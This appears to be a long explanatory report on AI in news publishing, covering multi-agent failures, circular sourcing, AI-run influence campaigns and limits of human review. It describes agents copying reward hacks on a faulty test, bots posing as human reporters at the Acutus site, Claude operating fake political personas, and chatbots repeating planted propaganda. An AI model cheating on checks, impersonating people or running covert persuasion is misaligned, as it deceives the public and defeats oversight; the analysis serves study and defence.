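*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, testing 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement with matched computing budgets. Systems that simply joined the results of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while those in which a central agent checked the others' work amplified them 4.4 times.

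The figures of 17 and four estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures create, not the increase in wrong answers. The separate agents failed at 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53%. Teams with a central checker failed at 54%. Checking by other agents reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, but coordination used computing effort that a single agent could spend on the task.

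The average effect of using several agents hides large differences between tasks. Teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial research, where agents could investigate separate questions at the same time. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at a planning game in which each move depended on the last. A publishing pipeline involves both kinds of work. Several agents can usefully research different parts of a story, but adding agents between drafting and headline writing mostly adds handoffs.

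Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of such teams into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. The types fall into three groups:

- specification failures, such as an agent that departs from its task or role
- misalignment between agents, such as one that withholds information or ignores a colleague's message
- verification failures, in which a check is missing, incomplete or wrong

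The scheme is useful because different kinds of failure need different fixes. The error in the landfill headline arose between agents, when the research note left out the doubt about the sample. A more capable reviewer would not have helped unless it also received the laboratory's message.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Agents can also pick up bad methods from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The tasks were all programming problems, not publishing tasks, and each had one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade the trick that would pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

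In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their colleagues' submissions. Among those who found a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who found only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated as well. Even when a cheat had been rejected, agents could still see in the record a method that passed the faulty test.

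Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2, but a single warning did much less once the system had accepted a cheat. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the lower figure.

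Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in news pipelines, but these pipelines have rules that an agent could follow without serving their purpose. If a validator requires a source for every claim, a writing agent might attach a barely relevant link. Vaid's results suggest starting each article with a fresh agent and keeping such drafts, even rejected ones, out of the examples given to other writing agents.

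### When published text returns as a source

A published error can go back into the pipeline as evidence. Suppose a site wrongly reports that a bridge will close in May, and two other automated sites rewrite the report. When the first site prepares a follow-up, its verifier searches the web, finds the same date on the other two sites and marks the claim as confirmed. The false claim about hot springs in Tasmania could have gained support this way.

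Extra sources, like extra reviewers, help only if their errors are independent. Three outlets that each get a particular kind of fact wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong 0.1% of the time if they check it separately, but 10% of the time if two of them copy the third. Rewriting makes the copying harder to detect because the wording no longer matches and the original attribution may be missing.

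Some publishers create this kind of repetition deliberately. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, later estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so the group suggested that they might be meant mainly for the software that gathers text for language models.

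The articles could influence a chatbot through its training data or through a web search it makes while answering. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. Only a third of the questions were neutral, while the rest assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it.

Other researchers found a smaller effect. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reported that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the material was disputed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, found citations of a wider range of Russian state-linked sources in a little over 10% of answers to neutral questions about the war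 in Ukraine and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

The studies used different claims, questions and chatbots, so their figures do not contradict one another. NewsGuard's 33% is a reasonable estimate for known falsehoods when the user applies some pressure, but a poor one for ordinary questions. All three tests date from 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the references to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than to successful manipulation of the models. This is less reassuring for automated publishers than for ordinary chatbot users, because a pipeline that looks for stories nobody else has covered will often search in data voids. It may then publish what it finds, which gives the next search one more apparent source.

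Hostile text in a source can also steer an agent. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that malicious advice lowered the average success of six models by about 41 percentage points.

To guard against circular confirmation, a verifier has to count original sources instead of web pages. It can trace each report to the earliest version it can find, treat all the copies as one source, and exclude the publisher's own articles and anything that cites them. For the bridge, it would look for the highway department's notice. If it finds only other news sites, the claim is still unconfirmed, however many repeat it.

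## How far have political influence campaigns been automated?

Influence campaigns can make an opinion look widely shared by repeating it from many accounts. A hundred accounts that praise a candidate look like a hundred supporters, even if one person runs them all. Campaigns used this tactic long before language models existed, but they needed staff to write the posts and operate the accounts.

Software has since taken over much of the writing and, in at least one case, the decisions about what each account should do. In the campaigns that AI companies have exposed, people still set the goals and designed the false identities, and in the most successful one they also did most of the research and writing. Researchers have automated more in simulations, where no real person reads the posts, and forecasts go further, predicting large campaigns that run themselves.

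### Campaigns that AI companies have exposed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the clearest example of a model making tactical decisions. A commercial service ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views. Anthropic's model, Claude, decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post, depending on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting pictures.

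Claude in effect chose which posts to respond to as well as writing the responses. The option to ignore a post is useful to the operator of an influence campaign, because an account that replies to everything is easy to recognise as a bot. CounterCloud had combined similar functions in 2023, but it never sent its tweets, whereas the accounts using Claude engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts.

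That figure counts the accounts the service interacted with, and doesn't show how many of their owners noticed or changed their minds. None of the content went viral, but the operator may not have minded, since the service aimed for long-term engagement and promoted moderate political views. The clients' messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any state. Anthropic described this kind of use as semi-autonomous.

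People did far more of the work in the two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The Russian campaign used the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russians appeared to control the centre through an invented identity and recruited people in the region, apparently without telling them who they were working for. Those employees, rather than a language model, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

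The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work, mostly to write reports to an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably ran the centre (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026).

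The group used ChatGPT to help make some of its fakes, including forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a clip of a supposed employee of the state water company, who claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

The Iranian campaign invented at least seven journalists and pitched their articles about the US–Iran war to real publications. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The campaign used ChatGPT to improve the drafts, prepare the pitches and write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

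OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and most score 1 or 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Their success seems to have depended on things AI did not supply, such as local staff and editors willing to accept articles from strangers. OpenAI observed that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

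Even the Russian rating needs some caution. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes operatives using ChatGPT to update their bosses. Operatives have a reason to exaggerate their results in such updates. The fact-checks and official denials are better evidence because they came from outside the campaign, but a denial proves only that a rumour reached officials, not that the public believed it.

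A Chinese campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also depended on staff. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for posts opposing new data centres in the United States, written in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The operators were probably a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial-level government.

These reports can't show how common automation is, because each company sees only what passes through its own models. Someone who writes reports with ChatGPT may write posts with another model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) argues that covert operators have good reason to avoid a company's servers, where the company can detect and expose them. Companies have no record of what a model writes on an operator's own computer, so the most automated campaigns may be the least likely to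 appear in these reports.

### Acutus

Outsiders know an unusual amount about The Wire by Acutus, a political news site, because its operators left its editorial records open to anyone with a web browser. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for the site and wanted comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already gave the article's title and offered only a written question-and-answer interview.

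Calvin sent it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reports finding no public trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says the same "reporter" had also emailed the campaign group in February, asking it to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

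The site launched on December 29, 2025, and published 94 articles in less than four months. It had no bylines or named editors, yet it advertised "independent reporting". Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written.

Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code supports the same conclusion. The software it sent to each visitor's browser included the operators' editorial interface. This had a box for background information for the AI to use in the story, another for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask, and a button to generate a draft. A public database also held the review record of every article.

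Johnston used these traces to reconstruct the process, and calls the reconstruction a best guess. Someone entered a topic and background material, and software wrote the article. AI reviewers then checked its facts, style, quotations and sources, flagged problems and suggested corrections. A person presumably accepted or rejected the suggestions and clicked to publish.

The person seems to have worked fast. The median time between the first and last resolved problems was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of ten seconds later. The automated reviewer marked 42 of the 94 articles (45%) "needs_revision" overall, but the site published them all.

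Both figures have innocent explanations. The 44 seconds exclude any time the person spent reading before resolving the first problem. The verdict may also have been out of date, if the software didn't rerun the review after someone made the corrections. So the record doesn't prove that all 42 articles still had faults when they were published, but it does show that the check was only advisory. Acutus probably had a human in the loop in the formal sense, but that is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the articles.

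Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as a production of independent journalists. If Johnston's reading of the code is right, Fuller was answering interview questions from a program that posed as a human. For another article, Acutus contacted the clients of a consulting firm run by an AI-safety advocate and asked whether they would keep working with him. Such a message could drive away clients even if nobody read the article.

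Who paid for the site is much less certain. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. One Acutus article quoted Hynes as an expert, and others favoured the interests of Novus's clients. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence that Novus and Acutus were connected, but it does not prove that Novus ran the site.

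The rest of the evidence is weaker. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums) financed mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Johnston inferred that the super PAC "may be" using Acutus to promote its agenda. He produced no evidence of a payment or contract, and a business relationship between two firms doesn't show that either paid for a particular website. Johnston also has a personal stake, since he believes that the same political network attacked him through an anonymous account.

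Landymore called the links circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, and OpenAI had not answered a request for comment by then. OpenAI and Leading the Future later distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. None of these accounts includes a reply from Hynes or Novus. Acutus published nothing new between Johnston's article and Plagiarism Today's report.

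Several Acutus articles about Senate races in the November 2026 midterm elections supported Republicans in Alaska, New Hampshire and Maine and attacked Democrats in Michigan. Plagiarism Today found that the site received almost no traffic, so the articles are very unlikely to have affected the results. Automation didn't add much volume either, since Acutus published less than one article a day, which a single freelance writer could have managed. A more likely benefit was secrecy, because the site had no reporters who might ask who was paying.

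### What researchers have automated in simulations

Olejnik tested whether political text could be both written and graded on ordinary consumer hardware, without a cloud service or a human rater. Four small language models, each using eight personas ranging from far left to far right, replied to 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In each discussion, every model and persona combination replied once to the original post and once to the comment that the original poster had found most convincing, for a total of 11,520 replies.

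One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, then graded all the replies from 1 to 5 for style, tone and political stance. Each reply's fidelity to its persona was the average of these three scores. Median fidelity was between 4.1 and 4.3, depending on the model, and no model ever refused to play its persona. Qwen gave its own replies the lowest fidelity scores of the four, although a model grading its own work would normally be expected to be lenient.

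The models were worse at following simpler instructions, such as writing about 300 characters. Only 3% to 25% of their replies to original posts came within 20% of that length. When the far-left and far-right personas had to answer a counter-argument, the share of their replies that Qwen graded as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%. Arguing with such an account may therefore prompt it to write more of the material that its operator wants to spread.

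Olejnik concludes that fully automated production of influence content is within reach. The experiment supports that conclusion for writing and grading, but a campaign also involves managing social media accounts and persuading an audience, which the experiment didn't test. Only a model graded the replies, so the results don't show whether people would find the personas believable.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied coordination among 50 agents on a simulated social network. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they met regularly to review results and vote on tactics.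 The researchers ran each version three times.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Original posts that used the campaign's hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
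| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Agents that were told who their teammates were supported each other nearly as much as agents that planned as a group. Even the agents that knew only the goal directed 82% of their re-shares to one another. Choosing accounts at random would have produced about 18%, because only nine of the other 49 accounts belonged to the campaign. The hashtag probably helped them find each other, since nobody else knew it at the start. The accounts in a real campaign of this kind might need to communicate very little, which would leave investigators fewer messages to find.

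The effect on ordinary users was smaller and less certain. They re-shared more of the campaign's posts but did not comment more, and the campaign's audience did not become more varied. Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it. One account in five belonged to the campaign, a far larger share than an operator could hope for on a major platform.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger simulation, which divided a campaign into ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. A manager agent gave private guidance to 1,000 operator accounts, which posted to a network of 10,000 simulated civilians. Each civilian had an opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. When a civilian encountered a relevant post, a language model rated the post's direction and persuasiveness. A formula then moved the civilian's opinion based on those ratings,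 how much the civilian trusted the source and how often they had seen the post before.

To isolate the campaign's effect, the researchers ran the same population without it and calculated

lift = (change in average opinion with the campaign) − (change without it),

with the sign reversed when the campaign wanted to lower the score. If trust in an institution fell by 0.5 points with a campaign and by 0.2 without one, the lift would be 0.3.

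Over 13 pairs of runs, the lift was 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for distrust of public institutions. These are small movements on a ten-point scale, given that one account in 11 was an operator and about half the civilians interacted with one. The system also ran with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, so the software can handle a campaign of that size.

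The lift depends partly on the researchers' settings. The formula assumes that a post judged persuasive will move a civilian who trusts its source, and a set rate determines how far. Doubling that rate would roughly double the lift without making the campaign any better. Olejnik and colleagues therefore state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

The simulation is more useful for showing what investigators might miss. The campaigns about Russia and eating insects moved opinion by almost the same amount, but Russia appeared in 2.9% of the civilians' own posts and eating insects in 1.0%. If real audiences behave similarly, investigators who judge a campaign by how much people discuss its subject could overlook an effective one.

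Anthropic has also evaluated whether its models could run an influence campaign as agents. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, still needed substantial human direction. This fits the observed cases, but stronger models have appeared since, and the result is weak evidence of how much direction they need.

### The forecast of AI swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers from several disciplines published a warning about what such campaigns could become. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

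- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to people's responses and signals from the platform
- need minimal human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

The service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 already met part of this definition because it maintained consistent personas on two platforms. Accounts that learned from their results and changed tactics without the operator would be a large further step, and Anthropic did not describe any.

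The main danger in the forecast is false consensus. A swarm could introduce the same idea into many separate communities, in language suited to each, and its accounts could like one another's posts. Someone who meets the idea in a parenting group, a football forum and a local news thread might reasonably think that all kinds of people had come to it independently. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people often adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to believe than to evidence, and that real users would then repeat the idea.

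The formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k model judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the correlation between them, also gives a rough idea of how misleading a crowd of accounts run by one operator could be. If 1,000 accounts all express the operator's view, φ is 1 and they provide as much independent information as one person. If the operator varies their views enough to lower φ to 0.5, they still provide only about as much as two people, but a reader who sees 1,000 varied voices has no way of knowing this.

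The paper also describes other possible harms. A swarm could harass a journalist or an official with thousands of different messages that look like spontaneous anger. It could fill the web with text meant for language models, as the Pravda network appears to do. As people learned that many accounts were fake, they might stop trusting real strangers, retreat into private groups or listen only to celebrities and officials. Operators might welcome exposure because it would add to the confusion.

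Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are more likely on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on accountable news outlets. Schroeder and two co-authors later worked on IO Factory, so the simulation extends the same research programme and is not independent support for the forecast.

### Reach and persuasion

Past campaigns give some reason to doubt that more posts mean more influence. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used human operators to run a large campaign on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but argue that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure, and that its human staff were too slow and expensive to test and improve many messages,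 limits that AI could remove.

Automation can produce content more easily than it can attract readers. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought a main reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them, and that AI-generated content alone was not decisive. The Iranian campaign fits this pattern, since its invented journalists reached readers through established outlets while its own social media comments went largely unnoticed.

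There is better evidence that a language model can persuade someone who is paying attention. Schroeder and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which conversations with a model shifted deep-seated beliefs. Olejnik cites a field report from r/ChangeMyView, where AI-written comments could be more persuasive than people's, especially when personalised. Olejnik also describes work by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a small open model, after further training, matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o at persuasion in several settings. The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

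These results probably overstate what a swarm could do. Participants in a laboratory study have agreed to talk, and people who post on r/ChangeMyView are asking for counter-arguments, but most social media users scroll past a stranger's comment. The disagreement about swarms is therefore largely about whether patient, personal conversation can get attention that mass posting does not. An agent can spend months in a gardening group before it mentions politics, and it can do this in a thousand groups at once. A few human operators could not, so the failure of the 2016 campaign doesn't reliably predict what a persistent swarm would achieve.

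For now, the greater risk is probably AI-written material that enters through a channel with an existing audience, such as a news outlet or a popular account. The highest-rated campaigns got official or editorial attention through such channels or through convincing fakes, without needing a swarm.

### Detecting and discouraging swarms

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run continuous, publicly audited searches for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. These searches would not require anyone to judge whether a post is true. Simulations suggest that automated campaigns would show such similarity. In Orlando and colleagues' experiment, campaign agents' posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users, and their choices of what to re-share overlapped around three times as much. Olejnik also suggests that a persona that never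 wavers across very different subjects may be a sign of automation.

Operators would adapt by making their agents less alike. Real movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a detector will flag some genuine supporters. Suppose that 1% of a million accounts belong to swarms, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Automatically deleting every flagged account would remove 9,000 swarm accounts and 19,800 real people.

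A less drastic option in the paper is an "AI shield", which would label posts from suspicious accounts and let users hide them or rank them lower. Users could turn the shield off. But a swarm could file false reports against its opponents to get their posts labelled.

Another proposal is to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, discount fake engagement in their rankings and publish audited figures on bot traffic. This seems well suited to deterring commercial operators like the one Anthropic found, and OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign also resembled a service for hire. It would do less to deter a government that does not need the revenue. Platforms may also resist, because their advertising income depends on engagement figures that fake accounts inflate. Schroeder and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules through advertising markets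 and app stores, but warn that governments could misuse badly written rules against platforms they dislike.

They are more hesitant about using AI agents to answer a swarm. The agents would have to identify themselves clearly and act only after someone had verified the manipulation. A government could still use them to drown out its critics, and too many automated replies would crowd out human voices just as the swarm does.

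The paper also calls on AI companies to submit their models to standard tests of persuasiveness. Those tests could inform decisions about new models, but they would not restrain an operator who already has a capable open model. Each company also sees only part of a campaign. To help with this, a proposed "AI Influence Observatory" would have universities, civil-society groups and international bodies share evidence in a common format and publish verified reports of incidents. For example, OpenAI's records of a Russian operator's internal reports would be more informative if combined with a platform's records of who saw the resulting posts.

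A tool that detects coordinated accounts would probably have missed Acutus, which had a website and an email address but no known network of fake followers. It was exposed after Calvin thought an interview request looked odd and Johnston checked whether the reporter existed.

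## What can a human checkpoint catch, and where should it stand?

What a reviewer can stop depends largely on when they see an article and how long they have to check it. At Acutus, the recorded part of a review took a median of 44 seconds, so human approval probably stopped very little.

### The options and what they cost

Suppose a site produces 100 articles a day. An editor who spends six minutes on each before approving it needs ten hours a day. Six minutes is about long enough to read 1,440 words once, so the editor would have no time to open a source. Spending 20 minutes checking each article against its sources would take more than 33 hours, which is more than four editors can do in an eight-hour day.

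The table assumes six minutes per article.

| Checkpoint | Reviewer's time per day | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every article | 10 hours | Any article, before publication | Errors the reviewer misses |
| Approval of the 10 riskiest | 1 hour | Those 10, before publication | Dangerous articles that look routine |
| Random sample of 10 | 1 hour | Repeated faults, once someone notices them | Most one-off errors |
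| Review of every article after publication | 10 hours | The further spread of an error | Harm done before the correction |
| Power to halt the system | Minutes, with someone on call | Later articles | Everything already published |

Sending only the articles that a classifier flags as risky to a person for approval is the way to review the worst cases with the least staff time. But if a site produces one dangerous article a day and the classifier recognises 90% of them, about 36 a year will be published without human review.

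A random sample is better for measuring quality than for stopping errors. If an editor draws 300 articles at random and finds no serious error, the publisher can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because a site with a 1% error rate would produce a clean sample of 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At ten articles a day, the sample takes a month to collect. The calculation assumes that the editor recognises every serious error. If the editor recognises only half of them, the publisher can only be confident that the rate is below about 2%.

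Even a true rate just under 1% would mean nearly one serious error a day at this site. Rarer serious errors are even harder to find by sampling. If one article in 10,000 falsely accuses somebody of a crime, the site will publish one about every 100 days, but a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one.

Halting the system takes almost no time, but somebody has to notice the problem first. If articles go out evenly around the clock, the site publishes 33 of them while its owner sleeps for eight hours. Ordinary code can help by stopping publication when output suddenly doubles or the checker stops responding, and by requiring a person to restart publication.

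### When a check is worth the time

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple way to decide whether to check everything. In its test, an AI model had to check a short financial brief against nine lines of company accounts. Each line took three minutes to look up, so a full check took 27 minutes, while a missed error wasted ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line therefore saved time on average if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer.

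The 4.5% figure assumes that a full check finds the error. For a reviewer who misses some, checking pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an escaped error > cost of the check.

If a check takes six minutes, each published error wastes ten hours, and the editor catches 80% of errors, the check breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, a model reviewer let through 83 articles, two of them bad (2.4%), so adding this editor would be worthwhile. An editor who caught only 30% of errors would be worth adding only if the error rate were above 3.3%.

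The harm done by an error varies far more than the time needed to check for one. A wrong starting time for a village concert might take ten minutes to sort out. A six-minute check would then be worthwhile only if at least three-quarters of such notices were wrong. If a false accusation does harm equivalent to 1,000 lost hours, checking is worthwhile even when one article in 8,000 contains one. This is the best argument for sorting articles by risk, provided that the publisher counts the harm to the person accused as well as its own legal bills.

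### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients do a job close to an editor's. In a simulation described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

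The study was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would read the replies. It also can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing unaided. Still, some of the failures probably reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes between accepting false information from an AI and failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

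*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be found only by applying the rules about which emissions count, although those rules appeared on every screen. An editor may similarly spot a wrong date far more easily than a sentence that reports a council's discussion as a decision. Since every worker saw AI suggestions, the low figure could be due to hard rules as much as to trust in the AI.

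Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions, both good and bad, so they let more errors through, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Many publishing systems could create the same problem by letting editors approve a draft with one click but asking for a written reason to reject it. Offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, but workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

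Other evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may do better here because they can check the note against a recording or their own memory of what was said. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. But the doctors in the Biro experiment were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise is not enough.

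### Four newsrooms and an election

*The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) follows four Norwegian newsrooms through the 2025 parliamentary election. All four required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication. The broadcaster TV2 assigned a student intern to make its quiz that tells voters which parties agree with them. People completed it 918,000 times.

The intern used AI tools to search the parties' programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not consistently when it looked right. Four or five errors got into the quiz, which she attributed to not checking enough or to mistaken definitions. Before publication, an economics journalist caught an AI-generated question that used "working capital", a term that opponents of Norway's wealth tax favour. The intern hadn't recognised it as politically loaded.

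Reisjå and Løvlie point out that this catch depended on a colleague who had time to look, knew the subject and had the intern's trust. Newsrooms often adopt AI to save time, and journalists who hand their work to it get less practice at the skills they need to check it, which is the Catch-22 in the paper's title. At NRK, the other large broadcaster, the most experienced quiz maker in the study largely gave up on the AI tool because correcting its output took longer than doing the work himself. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a similar loss of time in medicine, based on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors.

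A journalist at the newspaper Dagbladet said colleagues had checked his quiz, but he did not know whether they had used AI. A newsroom can therefore record two human checks even when the same model helped write and review the text.

### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's 2026 post announcing that software would make most of these decisions. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

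Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Hyrax reports stronger evidence from a test with dangerous commands, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product, and a catch rate alone doesn't show how often the classifier blocked something harmless. The setting is also very different from a newsroom, because a programmer sees a short technical command in the middle of other work, whereas reading text is an editor's main task. Still, an editor who has to review 100 mostly sound articles faces the same temptation to approve without reading closely.

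Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People seem to consider substantial decisions more carefully. A news editor could therefore review the day's story plan, with the proposed subjects, sources and angles, before any agent starts writing, and later read only the riskier articles in full. Experienced Claude Code users have moved in a similar direction, approving fewer single steps but interrupting the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

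### What the finished text cannot reveal

Even a careful reader cannot detect some failures from the article alone. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), a study based on 16 interviews, also tested whether three AI systems could find figures from a German investigation that was freely available online. Two did not find them, and the third gave incorrect figures. All three answered correctly once the researchers supplied the web address. An editor checking an article based on the first searches could confirm every source it cited and still not know that the best one was missing.

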